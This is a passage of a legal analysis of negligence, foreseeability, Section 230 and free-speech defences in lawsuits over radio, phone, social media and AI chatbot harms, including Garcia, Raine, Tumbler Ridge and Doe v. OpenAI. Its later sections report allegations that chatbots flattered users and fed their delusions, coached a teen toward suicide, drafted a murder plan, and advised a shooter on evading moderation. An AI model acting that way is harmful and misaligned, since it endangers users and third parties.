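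The station also argued that it had no duty to control strangers. The court replied that this rule protects people who merely fail to help, not those who create the danger. It did not expect its decision to make shops liable whenever customers hurry to a sale. A shop's customers hurry because stock is limited, whereas KHJ had set up a race on public streets and urged listeners on by radio.

### Two crashes and two phones

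A court found Apple not liable for a crash caused by a distracted driver, even though it accepted that the crash was foreseeable. On Christmas Eve 2014, a man using FaceTime on his iPhone drove into the Modisette family's car, which had stopped on a Texas highway, and killed five-year-old Moriah Modisette. Her family alleged that Apple had applied in 2008 for a patent on technology to disable texting and similar functions while someone was driving, but released the driver's phone without it.

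California judges treat foreseeability as one of several factors when they decide whether to make an exception to the general duty of care. In *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018), a case about a driver who crashed while using his phone, the California Court of Appeal found that two other factors outweighed foreseeability. First, the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too loose. Apple had made it possible to use the phone while driving, but "[n]othing that Apple did induced" the driver's recklessness, and maps and coffee can distract drivers too. Second, a duty to lock drivers out would have been a heavy burden and would have blocked uses that California's legislature had chosen to allow, such as hands-free calls.

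The court also found no proximate cause, because it thought the gap between the design and the injuries was too wide. It expressly did not call the driver's misuse unforeseeable, which would have been the usual ground for treating it as a superseding cause.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, fared worse in a Georgia case over its "Speed Filter", which let users show how fast they were moving on a photo or video. In September 2015 Christal McGee hit Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour. According to the complaint, she had just told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 to post it on Snapchat.

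Snap first claimed immunity under Section 230 and lost on appeal in 2018. The same appeals court then ruled for Snap in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2020), holding that Snap owed the Maynards no duty to change its design. The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that ruling in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), holding that manufacturers have no blanket exemption from their duty to design products carefully when third parties intentionally or wrongfully misuse them. The likelihood of misuse still matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, so Snap could raise it again at each stage.

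The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were treating 100 miles an hour as a game, knew of at least one earlier crash, and kept updating its software. Snap had warned users not to "Snap and drive." The trial judge thought McGee broke the causal chain by disregarding the warning, but the supreme court counted the warning among the facts suggesting that Snap foresaw the danger. Manins (2023), in *Snapchat Can't Shake Speed Filter Injury Suit*, reports that the appeals court later found the allegations of proximate cause sufficient as well. By then, more than seven years after the crash, the courts had ruled only on whether the case could proceed.

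Justice Colvin, who wrote the Georgia opinion, reasoned that it did not conflict with *Modisette* because the Maynards alleged that Snap had encouraged the speeding, while nobody had alleged that Apple had. No majority joined that part of the opinion. Three justices objected that it gave too little weight to what companies spend on discovery in cases they eventually win. Colvin's distinction is still the most convincing explanation of the two results, and it also fits *Weirum*, where the station offered a prize for the haste that killed the driver.

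### Design as the company's own conduct

In the federal Speed Filter case, the courts decided how far Section 230 reaches. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Two of the families alleged that news articles, a petition, at least three accidents and an earlier lawsuit had put Snap on notice. A trial judge dismissed their suit under Section 230.

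The Ninth Circuit revived the parents' suit against Snap in *Lemmon*. It held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, and Snap could have made the app safer without altering anything its users posted. But the court said the parents could not blame Snap for showing their sons other people's speeding videos, even if those videos had encouraged the boys to speed. It left causation for the trial judge to decide.

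Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought that Section 230 probably still applies when a design defect leads users to produce harmful content, which would cover most lawsuits. He also expected the parents to lose eventually. His reading leaves plaintiffs few viable claims, since they must show that the design caused harm separate from what other people posted.

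### Knowing that terrorists use the service

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years. A federal statute allows victims to sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance."

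In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided and abetted an ISIS attack. The companies knew that ISIS used their services, but the family had not shown that they consciously took part in the attack. They had given ISIS no special treatment or encouragement, and their algorithms matched any content with any user likely to want it. The Court described their conduct as mostly "passive nonfeasance," or failure to act, and compared the platforms to email and cell phones.

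Because the claim failed on those grounds, the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to settle the scope of Section 230. In a companion case about ISIS videos on YouTube, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the Court had agreed to review a ruling that Section 230 barred most of the claims, but it sent the case back without deciding that question.

AI companies will quote the Court's remark that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illicit ends. The remark supports them less than it seems to, because the family had to prove aiding and abetting rather than negligence. Mexico had to prove the same in its suit against the gun makers.

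### The social media addiction cases

The largest test of these rules involves young people who say social media made them addicted, anxious or depressed. Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* counts more than 6,000 suits by individuals, school districts and states. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California state court cases, and a federal judge in Oakland oversees another large group.

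The companies argued that if anything had hurt the children, it was other users' posts, so Section 230 protected the companies. Kuhl divided the claims much as the Ninth Circuit had in *Lemmon*. In October 2023 she let the negligence claim proceed against all the defendants (*Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike*, 2024). In September 2025 she allowed 10 of 11 expert witnesses to testify that social media can cause such injuries. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) quotes her ruling that a company cannot be negligent for allowing content to appear, but can be liable for harm from "a feature or activity" in the platform's design or operation.

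That left a difficult question of causation, because a teenager who scrolls for six hours is exposed to the scrolling and the posts together. The companies asked Kuhl to end the first cases before trial. Kuhl ruled in November 2025 that Meta could tell the jury that content had caused the injuries of the first plaintiff, K.G.M., but that the jury would have to decide because K.G.M. had offered evidence about Instagram's features (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, those features included endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and recommendations meant to hold a user's attention.

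On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. Under the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jury decided whether YouTube was negligent and whether its negligence was "a substantial factor" in the harm. On the failure to warn, it decided whether YouTube knew or should have known that the platform was dangerous "when used by a minor in a reasonably foreseeable manner." The form had no separate question about whether the plaintiff's injury was foreseeable or whether someone else's act was a superseding cause. The jury answered yes to every question. Good Morning America (2026) reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on each one, one more than California requires.

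K.G.M., the 20-year-old plaintiff, won $3 million in compensation. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. The verdict does not bind judges in other cases, but it shows that jurors can blame a platform's design even when the defendants can point to other people's posts.

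Plaintiffs did not always win. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit claiming that the platforms had mishandled users' reports of harmful material, which is close to complaining that they left posts up. King & Spalding (2025), the law firm that defended TikTok, notes that the judge had earlier indicated that Section 230 and the First Amendment probably barred many of the claims.

The largest sum came from a case based on other laws. In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, ending a trial in Oakland. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reports that the federal judge approved the deal on August 26 and puts the payments at about $17 billion. Figures in other reports range from $16.68 billion (The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026)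 to "up to $18 billion" (AP, 2026). Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures.

The trial concerned four states' consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's data, which 29 states said Meta had broken. The settlement therefore did not resolve any question of foreseeability in negligence, and it did not end the suits by individuals and school districts.

### When the model writes the words

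The neighbor's company will prefer the comparison with Apple. The man with the bucket already wanted to drive somebody out, so the company could argue that its chatbot only made his plan possible, as the iPhone made the video call possible. But a recipe for poisonous gas is dangerous to anyone who follows it, while FaceTime is harmless until someone uses it at the wheel. The burdens also differ, because Apple would have had to block lawful calls, whereas the $200,000 filter in the earlier example would block only dangerous mixtures, which no legislature has approved.

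The comparison with Snap becomes stronger if the chatbot encouraged him. A radio station urges on a whole city, and the Speed Filter allegedly tempted drivers in general, but a chatbot can answer one person's plan with praise and suggestions. Such encouragement would make *Taamneh* a poor fit, since the platforms there did not encourage the attackers. The *Maynard* ruling on updates also matters to companies that revise their models every few weeks, because they design each new version knowing how people used the last one.

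The division between content and design does not carry over well to chatbots. A platform can say that a stranger wrote the harmful post and that it only built the page, but a chatbot's wording results from the developer's own training. The neighbor therefore does not have to separate harm caused by a feature from harm caused by someone else's words, which was the hardest part of K.G.M.'s case.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's answer?

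The main obstacle for an AI company is the third condition for immunity, that someone else provided the information. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Lemmon* that internet companies remain liable for content they create themselves. During oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that poetry or polemics written by AI would fall outside the protection.

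A company could answer that its model only recombines words that other people wrote and that the user chose the subject, but a journalist who learned chemistry from textbooks is still the author of an article about it. The company could also call the model a neutral tool, since courts do not treat a company as the author of whatever users produce with such tools. That argument works for a word processor, where the user composes the sentences, but the man with the bucket wrote a question and the model composed the recipe.

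The immunity is more plausible when a chatbot searches the web and repeats what it finds. If it copied a forum post word for word and named the forum, it would be acting much like a search engine. But if the post began with a warning never to mix the products indoors, and the chatbot's summary left the warning out, the company's system would have made the information more dangerous. A court could then find that the company had helped to develop that information. Immunity is therefore likely to vary between products, and sometimes between sentences in one reply.

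### Is the answer protected speech?

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as censorship, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. The radio station in *Weirum* raised the First Amendment as a defense, but the court held that the amendment does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act."

Two other precedents are more favorable to AI companies. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly out of concern for free speech. A company whose chatbot gave bad advice about cleaning products could argue for the same treatment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about which posts to display as a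 form of expression, and a developer could say the same about its choices in training a model.

The neighbor can point out that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom book, whereas the company's model wrote the recipe. The neighbor could also cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That case offers limited help because the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended to assist criminals, while the chatbot company was at most careless.

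A company that claims First Amendment protection for its chatbot's output weakens its defense that the output was unforeseeable. If nobody at the company could have predicted the recipe, it is hard to see how the recipe expressed the company's views. The company can avoid this contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information instead of its own right to speak. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other judges are free to disagree.

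The answer may also depend on what the injured person says the company should have done. The company would have a stronger free speech defense against a duty to keep its chatbot from deepening a user's despair, because that duty would affect far more conversation than a duty to check answers about household chemicals for combinations that produce poisonous gas. The chemical check would suppress almost no opinion or argument.

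## What has happened in the lawsuits over AI systems?

By early December 2026, judges had said very little about whether harm from a chatbot is foreseeable. The fullest ruling came before trial in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. That month a Georgia court ended a defamation suit against OpenAI, and in August a Florida jury found Tesla and the driver of one of its cars each partly at fault for a deadly crash. People have filed dozens of suits since then, mostly against OpenAI, but these still consist almost entirely of allegations and the defendants' responses.

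### A duty to the app's users

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play characters. One of the chatbots he talked to imitated Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In response to the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty of care.

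Judge Anne Conway accepted part of that argument. In Florida, someone who would not otherwise have to prevent a suicide acquires that duty by taking custody or control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this.

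Conway found a duty on a broader ground. She relied on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which a man's trenching machine struck a buried power cable. Under that decision, a duty of care arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others," and a later Florida case adds that the defendant must be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous. Conway held that, if this was true, they had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing it to the public, and they could control that risk.

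Florida judges ask a broad question about foreseeability when deciding duty, and consider the particular injury under proximate cause. Conway therefore did not have to decide, when ruling on duty, whether anyone could have foreseen what the Daenerys character would write to Sewell, or that he would die. In a state where judges deciding duty ask about the individual plaintiff's injury, the defendants could more easily have argued that they owed no duty. Abungu recommends much the same approach as Florida's for autonomous agents.

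Causation came up mainly in Garcia's other claims. The defendants wanted the failure-to-warn claim dismissed because Garcia had not alleged that she restricted Sewell's use of technology or usually read warnings. Florida plaintiffs who ignored a product's label lose such claims, because a better warning would not have helped them. But Conway knew of no case requiring a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings, and Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers.

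The product claims raised the distinction between content and design that the Ninth Circuit had drawn in the Speed Filter case. Garcia complained about what the characters wrote. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway let the claims proceed as far as they concerned the design, reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects."

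Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Her complaint alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of the model underlying Character A.I. and that internal reports had described its defects. Conway thought these allegations described more than ignored red flags. She also distinguished *Taamneh*, where Twitter had offered everyone the same service, because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies.

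Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the negligence claim go forward. The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death or any appeals court reviewed the ruling on duty. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they are free to reject it.

### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

The Georgia case tested a theory close to Rane's, that a developer who knows its model behaves erratically should be held responsible for the results. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation, and the chatbot falsely described Mark Walters, who hosts radio programs about gun rights, as accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew that the chatbot invented things and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued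 OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on May 19, 2025 (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025).

Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the relevant parts of Cason's order. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would make false statements. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake." On Walters's theory, she wrote, OpenAI would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took," which would amount to strict liability.

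Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading," and Walters did not rebut this. Cason also counted the company's warnings to users in its favor.

OpenAI foresaw errors, since it warned about them. It still won, because foreseeing a harm does not by itself prove a failure to take reasonable care. The *Carroll Towing* formula works the same way. A plaintiff who identified an inexpensive precaution and showed that OpenAI had skipped it would have presented a different case.

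The order is also a weak precedent for physical injuries. It comes from a trial court, and Cason had other sufficient grounds for it: the journalist never believed the accusation, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Her reliance on warnings would help the company little in the neighbor's case, because the neighbor never saw the chatbot's disclaimers and could not have checked its answers. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the industry standard is also a problem because OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets it and will therefore nearly always meet it, while smaller developers may not. The negligence rule that a whole industry can be careless, which Choi describes, partly addresses this problem.

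### Tesla and the distracted driver

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to compare the fault of a careless driver with that of the company that made his driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with the system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

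Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame the company. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could hold the driver's conduct against them. Before trial, the judge held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. The system included warnings for inattentive drivers, which made it hard for Tesla to argue that it could not have foreseen driver inattention.

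In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. The bystanders' compensation totaled about $129 million. In *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Marquette reports that Tesla's share was more than $42 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee's share of the blame reduced what Tesla had to pay but did not end its liability. The jury was deciding claims about a defective product and inadequate warnings, not negligence.

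In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law*, Tesla repeated that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The company argued that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law," according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, and it settled at least four other Autopilot suits after losing.

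The verdict may not last, because Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states asked that court in July 2026 to rule for Tesla, order a new trial or at least cut the punitive damages. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, joined by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, also supports Tesla. A ruling that a distracted driver is the only legal cause of such a crash would help any developer whose customers ignore instructions to supervise its system.

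### Suicide

The best-known pending case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued that August for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. On foreseeability, they argue that his death was the predictable result of design choices, not an "unforeseen edge case". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not use it in conversations about self-harm.

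That allegation concerns breach more than foreseeability. It identifies a precaution that OpenAI already had, which Walters failed to do. The parents must still prove that the technology would have worked on conversations about suicide, which are harder to recognize than requests for song lyrics, and that ending the conversations would have saved Adam.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed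 more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

These are arguments about factual cause, namely that Adam might have died without ChatGPT. They could persuade a jury, but they make it harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen the danger. A chatbot that urges a boy to seek help 100 times is responding to signs of suicidal thinking, whether or not anyone at the company read them.

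In its answer, OpenAI also blamed Adam's own misuse, including what it called his "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms of use bar minors from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and bar everyone from using it for self-harm. But like the Buffalo school's safety regulations, these terms suggest that the company foresaw the danger. They may still matter to comparative fault if a California jury is willing to assign fault to a suicidal teenager.

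Other families make similar claims in the San Francisco proceeding that coordinates suits over ChatGPT. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco. *Case Update*, from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, adds Alameda and San Diego. The suits concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Coordination lets one judge rule on legal questions common to all the cases, including those that bear on foreseeability, such as whether OpenAI owed its users a duty to protect them from suicide.

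Judge Ethan Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer yet. In August 2026 he was still appointing the lawyers who would lead the proceeding for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### Dangerous medical advice

A few plaintiffs complain simply of bad advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Under the usual test, this type of harm is easy to foresee, because people who get wrong medical advice often delay seeing a doctor. The harder issues will be whether OpenAI and the pastor each took reasonable care.

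The family of a teenager who died of an overdose has sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and giving medical advice without a license. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that OpenAI noted the teenager had used an earlier version that is no longer available.

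Replacing the old version does not excuse any carelessness in it. But the change may not help the family much, because courts generally bar plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove earlier negligence. The family would need records showing that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the problem while the old version was still in use.

### Violence against other people

When a user attacks someone else, the developer can blame the user's crime as well as argue that it did not know of the danger. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Their estates have sued separately, one in state court and one in federal court. The federal suit accuses OpenAI of designing the chatbot to flatter and validate its users,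 according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause that suit, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused. OpenAI had relied on a doctrine that lets federal courts defer to a parallel state case, but Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. His ruling appears to be the only one in 2026 on a motion to dismiss in the suits over chatbots and violence. It does not address foreseeability, so Conway's order appears to be the latest judicial discussion of foreseeability in these cases.

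If the estates prove what they allege, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that Soelberg's crime was independent of its chatbot. The link would be stronger than in the Chail case, in which an AI companion praised a man's plan to kill the Queen, because OpenAI's chatbot allegedly also gave Soelberg his motive.

#### Florida State University

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also raised a separate free speech defense, and the widow responds that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech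 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

OpenAI's claim that it "could not have known what he planned" could mean two things. If it means that none of its staff had read the conversations, the widow can reply that constructive knowledge includes what reasonable monitoring would have revealed. If it means that the gunman's messages gave no sign of a shooting, the transcripts should show whether that is true. If Florida law governs, establishing a duty under *McCain* does not require that OpenAI knew of this man's plan. The widow would need to allege that releasing ChatGPT created a general risk of violence that OpenAI could control. Conway found such an allegation sufficient in a suicide case, but a judge might hesitate to extend that reasoning to murder, where a second person's crime comes between the chatbot and the victim.

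A suit from November 2026 makes the most explicit allegation of help. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit claims that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment.

#### Tumbler Ridge

The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home, then six people at a school, and finally herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she described scenarios involving gun violence, but she opened a second one. OpenAI's staff had debated telling the police and decided against it.

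People present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in federal court in San Francisco on September 2. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, and they accuse its executives of protecting the company's public image at the expense of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government sued the following month, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

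OpenAI first argued that the suits belong in another country. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company as saying that judges and juries in British Columbia are "best suited" to issues involving the province's own police, schools and mental health care. Moving the suits would affect the law as well as the convenience of witnesses, because a judge in British Columbia would have to deal with the Supreme Court of Canada's decision protecting party hosts from liability. That court found the injury unforeseeable on the facts, and added that the hosts would have owed no duty even if it had been foreseeable, partly out of respect for the guest's own choices.

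OpenAI's argument about duty became public on December 7, in an unredacted version of a motion it had filed weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person."

The comparison is to a rule that began with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and two months later he did. California's supreme court held that a therapist who realizes, or should realize, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, a county had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood, and he then killed one. The same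 court refused to hold the county liable because there was no identifiable victim to warn.

OpenAI can use both decisions if California law applies. It never treated Van Rootselaar as a patient, and nothing reported so far shows that she named her victims in her chats. But the plaintiffs can argue that a rule about warning individuals does not fit a company that could have called one police force in a small town. They also have unusually strong evidence of notice, because OpenAI's own staff had recognized the danger and discussed what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). His apology does not create a legal duty, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue to a jury that no reasonable person would have called the police.

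Besides the missing call, the victims can argue that ChatGPT itself helped the shooter. OpenAI would then be answering for its own product as well as for failing to control a stranger. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding the company's moderation, and IT之家 says ChatGPT reportedly told her how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI responds that the plaintiffs quote her chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

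The 1,800 refusals are good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked much of the time, and so of reasonable care. But they do little to show that the company had no way of knowing about her, because the software recorded a pattern of refusals that somebody could have noticed. How much that pattern would have revealed depends on how many other users have a similar one and never hurt anyone, a number that OpenAI has and the victims do not.

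OpenAI also disputes causation. The plaintiffs claim that updates in fall 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. According to the company, after a series of cautious answers she said she disliked the new version and would switch to another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, a jury might doubt that the chatbot contributed much to what she did in February. The drop does not affect the claim about the police, because a report in June 2025 would have come before it.

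By early December, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on duty or on moving the case. On December 3, she ruled that the plaintiffs could file their complaints publicly, including the quoted chats, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had argued that the Canadian police investigation, privacy law and a federal statute on stored communications required secrecy. Corley found none of these reasons sufficient. Unlike most plaintiffs at this stage, the victims already have many of the records that show what the company knew.

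### Harassment after a warning

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a former boyfriend harass her. According to her *Complaint* (2026), filed anonymously in San Francisco in April, he came to believe, with GPT-4o's encouragement, that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. When his family and friends urged him to see a mental health professional, he asked the chatbot, which told him he was a "level 10 in sanity." The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, published extracts from the complaint.

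He allegedly also had GPT-4o write false reports in a clinical style that described Doe as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes her argument that the speed and volume of these documents made the harassment "qualitatively different" from ordinary harassment. This argument may help her prove factual causation, because it counters the objection that a determined harasser would have done the same without the chatbot.

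Doe's strongest allegation about notice is that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the man in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons." If true, this would show that the company had reason to look closely at him. But he harassed Doe, which is a different type of harm from a massacre, so OpenAI could argue under section 29 that harassment was not the risk that should have led it to act. Doe's better reply is that anyone who followed up the flag would have read the conversations and seen that they mentioned her. A jury could then count harassment among the dangers that a reasonable review would have uncovered.

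On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on May 6 (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This was an emergency order to protect Doe, who said the man had recently left a mental health facility and would go back to ChatGPT. It did not decide any question of negligence. It did show that OpenAI can block a particular dangerous person, as the company had already done by suspending his accounts. After the order, OpenAI can hardly claim not to know about him if he returns.

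### What the defendants have relied on

No developer in these cases appears to have argued that its model was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the harm. Developers have instead relied on the user's conduct, their own lack of knowledge about the user, the absence of a duty, and free speech. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI uses "unforeseeable use" to describe what it says Adam did, not what ChatGPT did. In the case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known about the gunman's plan.

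Defendants have tactical reasons not to argue that a model's behavior was unforeseeable. OpenAI won against Walters partly because it had told users to expect mistakes, and a company that gives that warning cannot easily claim that it didn't foresee them. In California, a defendant that relied too heavily on the model's independence would run into the state's ban on the defense that an AI acted autonomously. A jury that hears a company describe its chatbot as unpredictable may also wonder why the company offered it to teenagers.

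| Case | Conduct behind the harm | Main defense | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | User's suicide | No special relationship; free speech | Judge found a duty adequately alleged; settled |
| *Walters* | Chatbot's false statement | Warnings and reasonable care | OpenAI won before trial |
| *Benavides* | Distracted driver | Driver was the sole cause | Tesla 33% at fault; on appeal |
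| *Raine* | User's suicide | ChatGPT not the cause; misuse | OpenAI has answered |
| Soelberg and Adams | Murder and suicide | Parallel state case | Federal judge refused to dismiss or pause |
| Florida State University | Mass shooting | Plan unknown; no duty to warn; free speech | Motion to dismiss filed |
| Tumbler Ridge | Mass shooting | Wrong country; no duty to warn police | Motions pending |
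| *Doe* | Harassment | None reported in court | Temporary order blocked the account |

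## How would different rulings change spending on alignment?

A developer can decide how much to spend on alignment by comparing the cost of each precaution with the damages it would avoid. Rulings on foreseeability and on users' misconduct affect that decision by changing the damages a developer expects to pay. The Hand formula, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *Carroll Towing*, requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss times its size (P × L). If the precaution only reduces the danger, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

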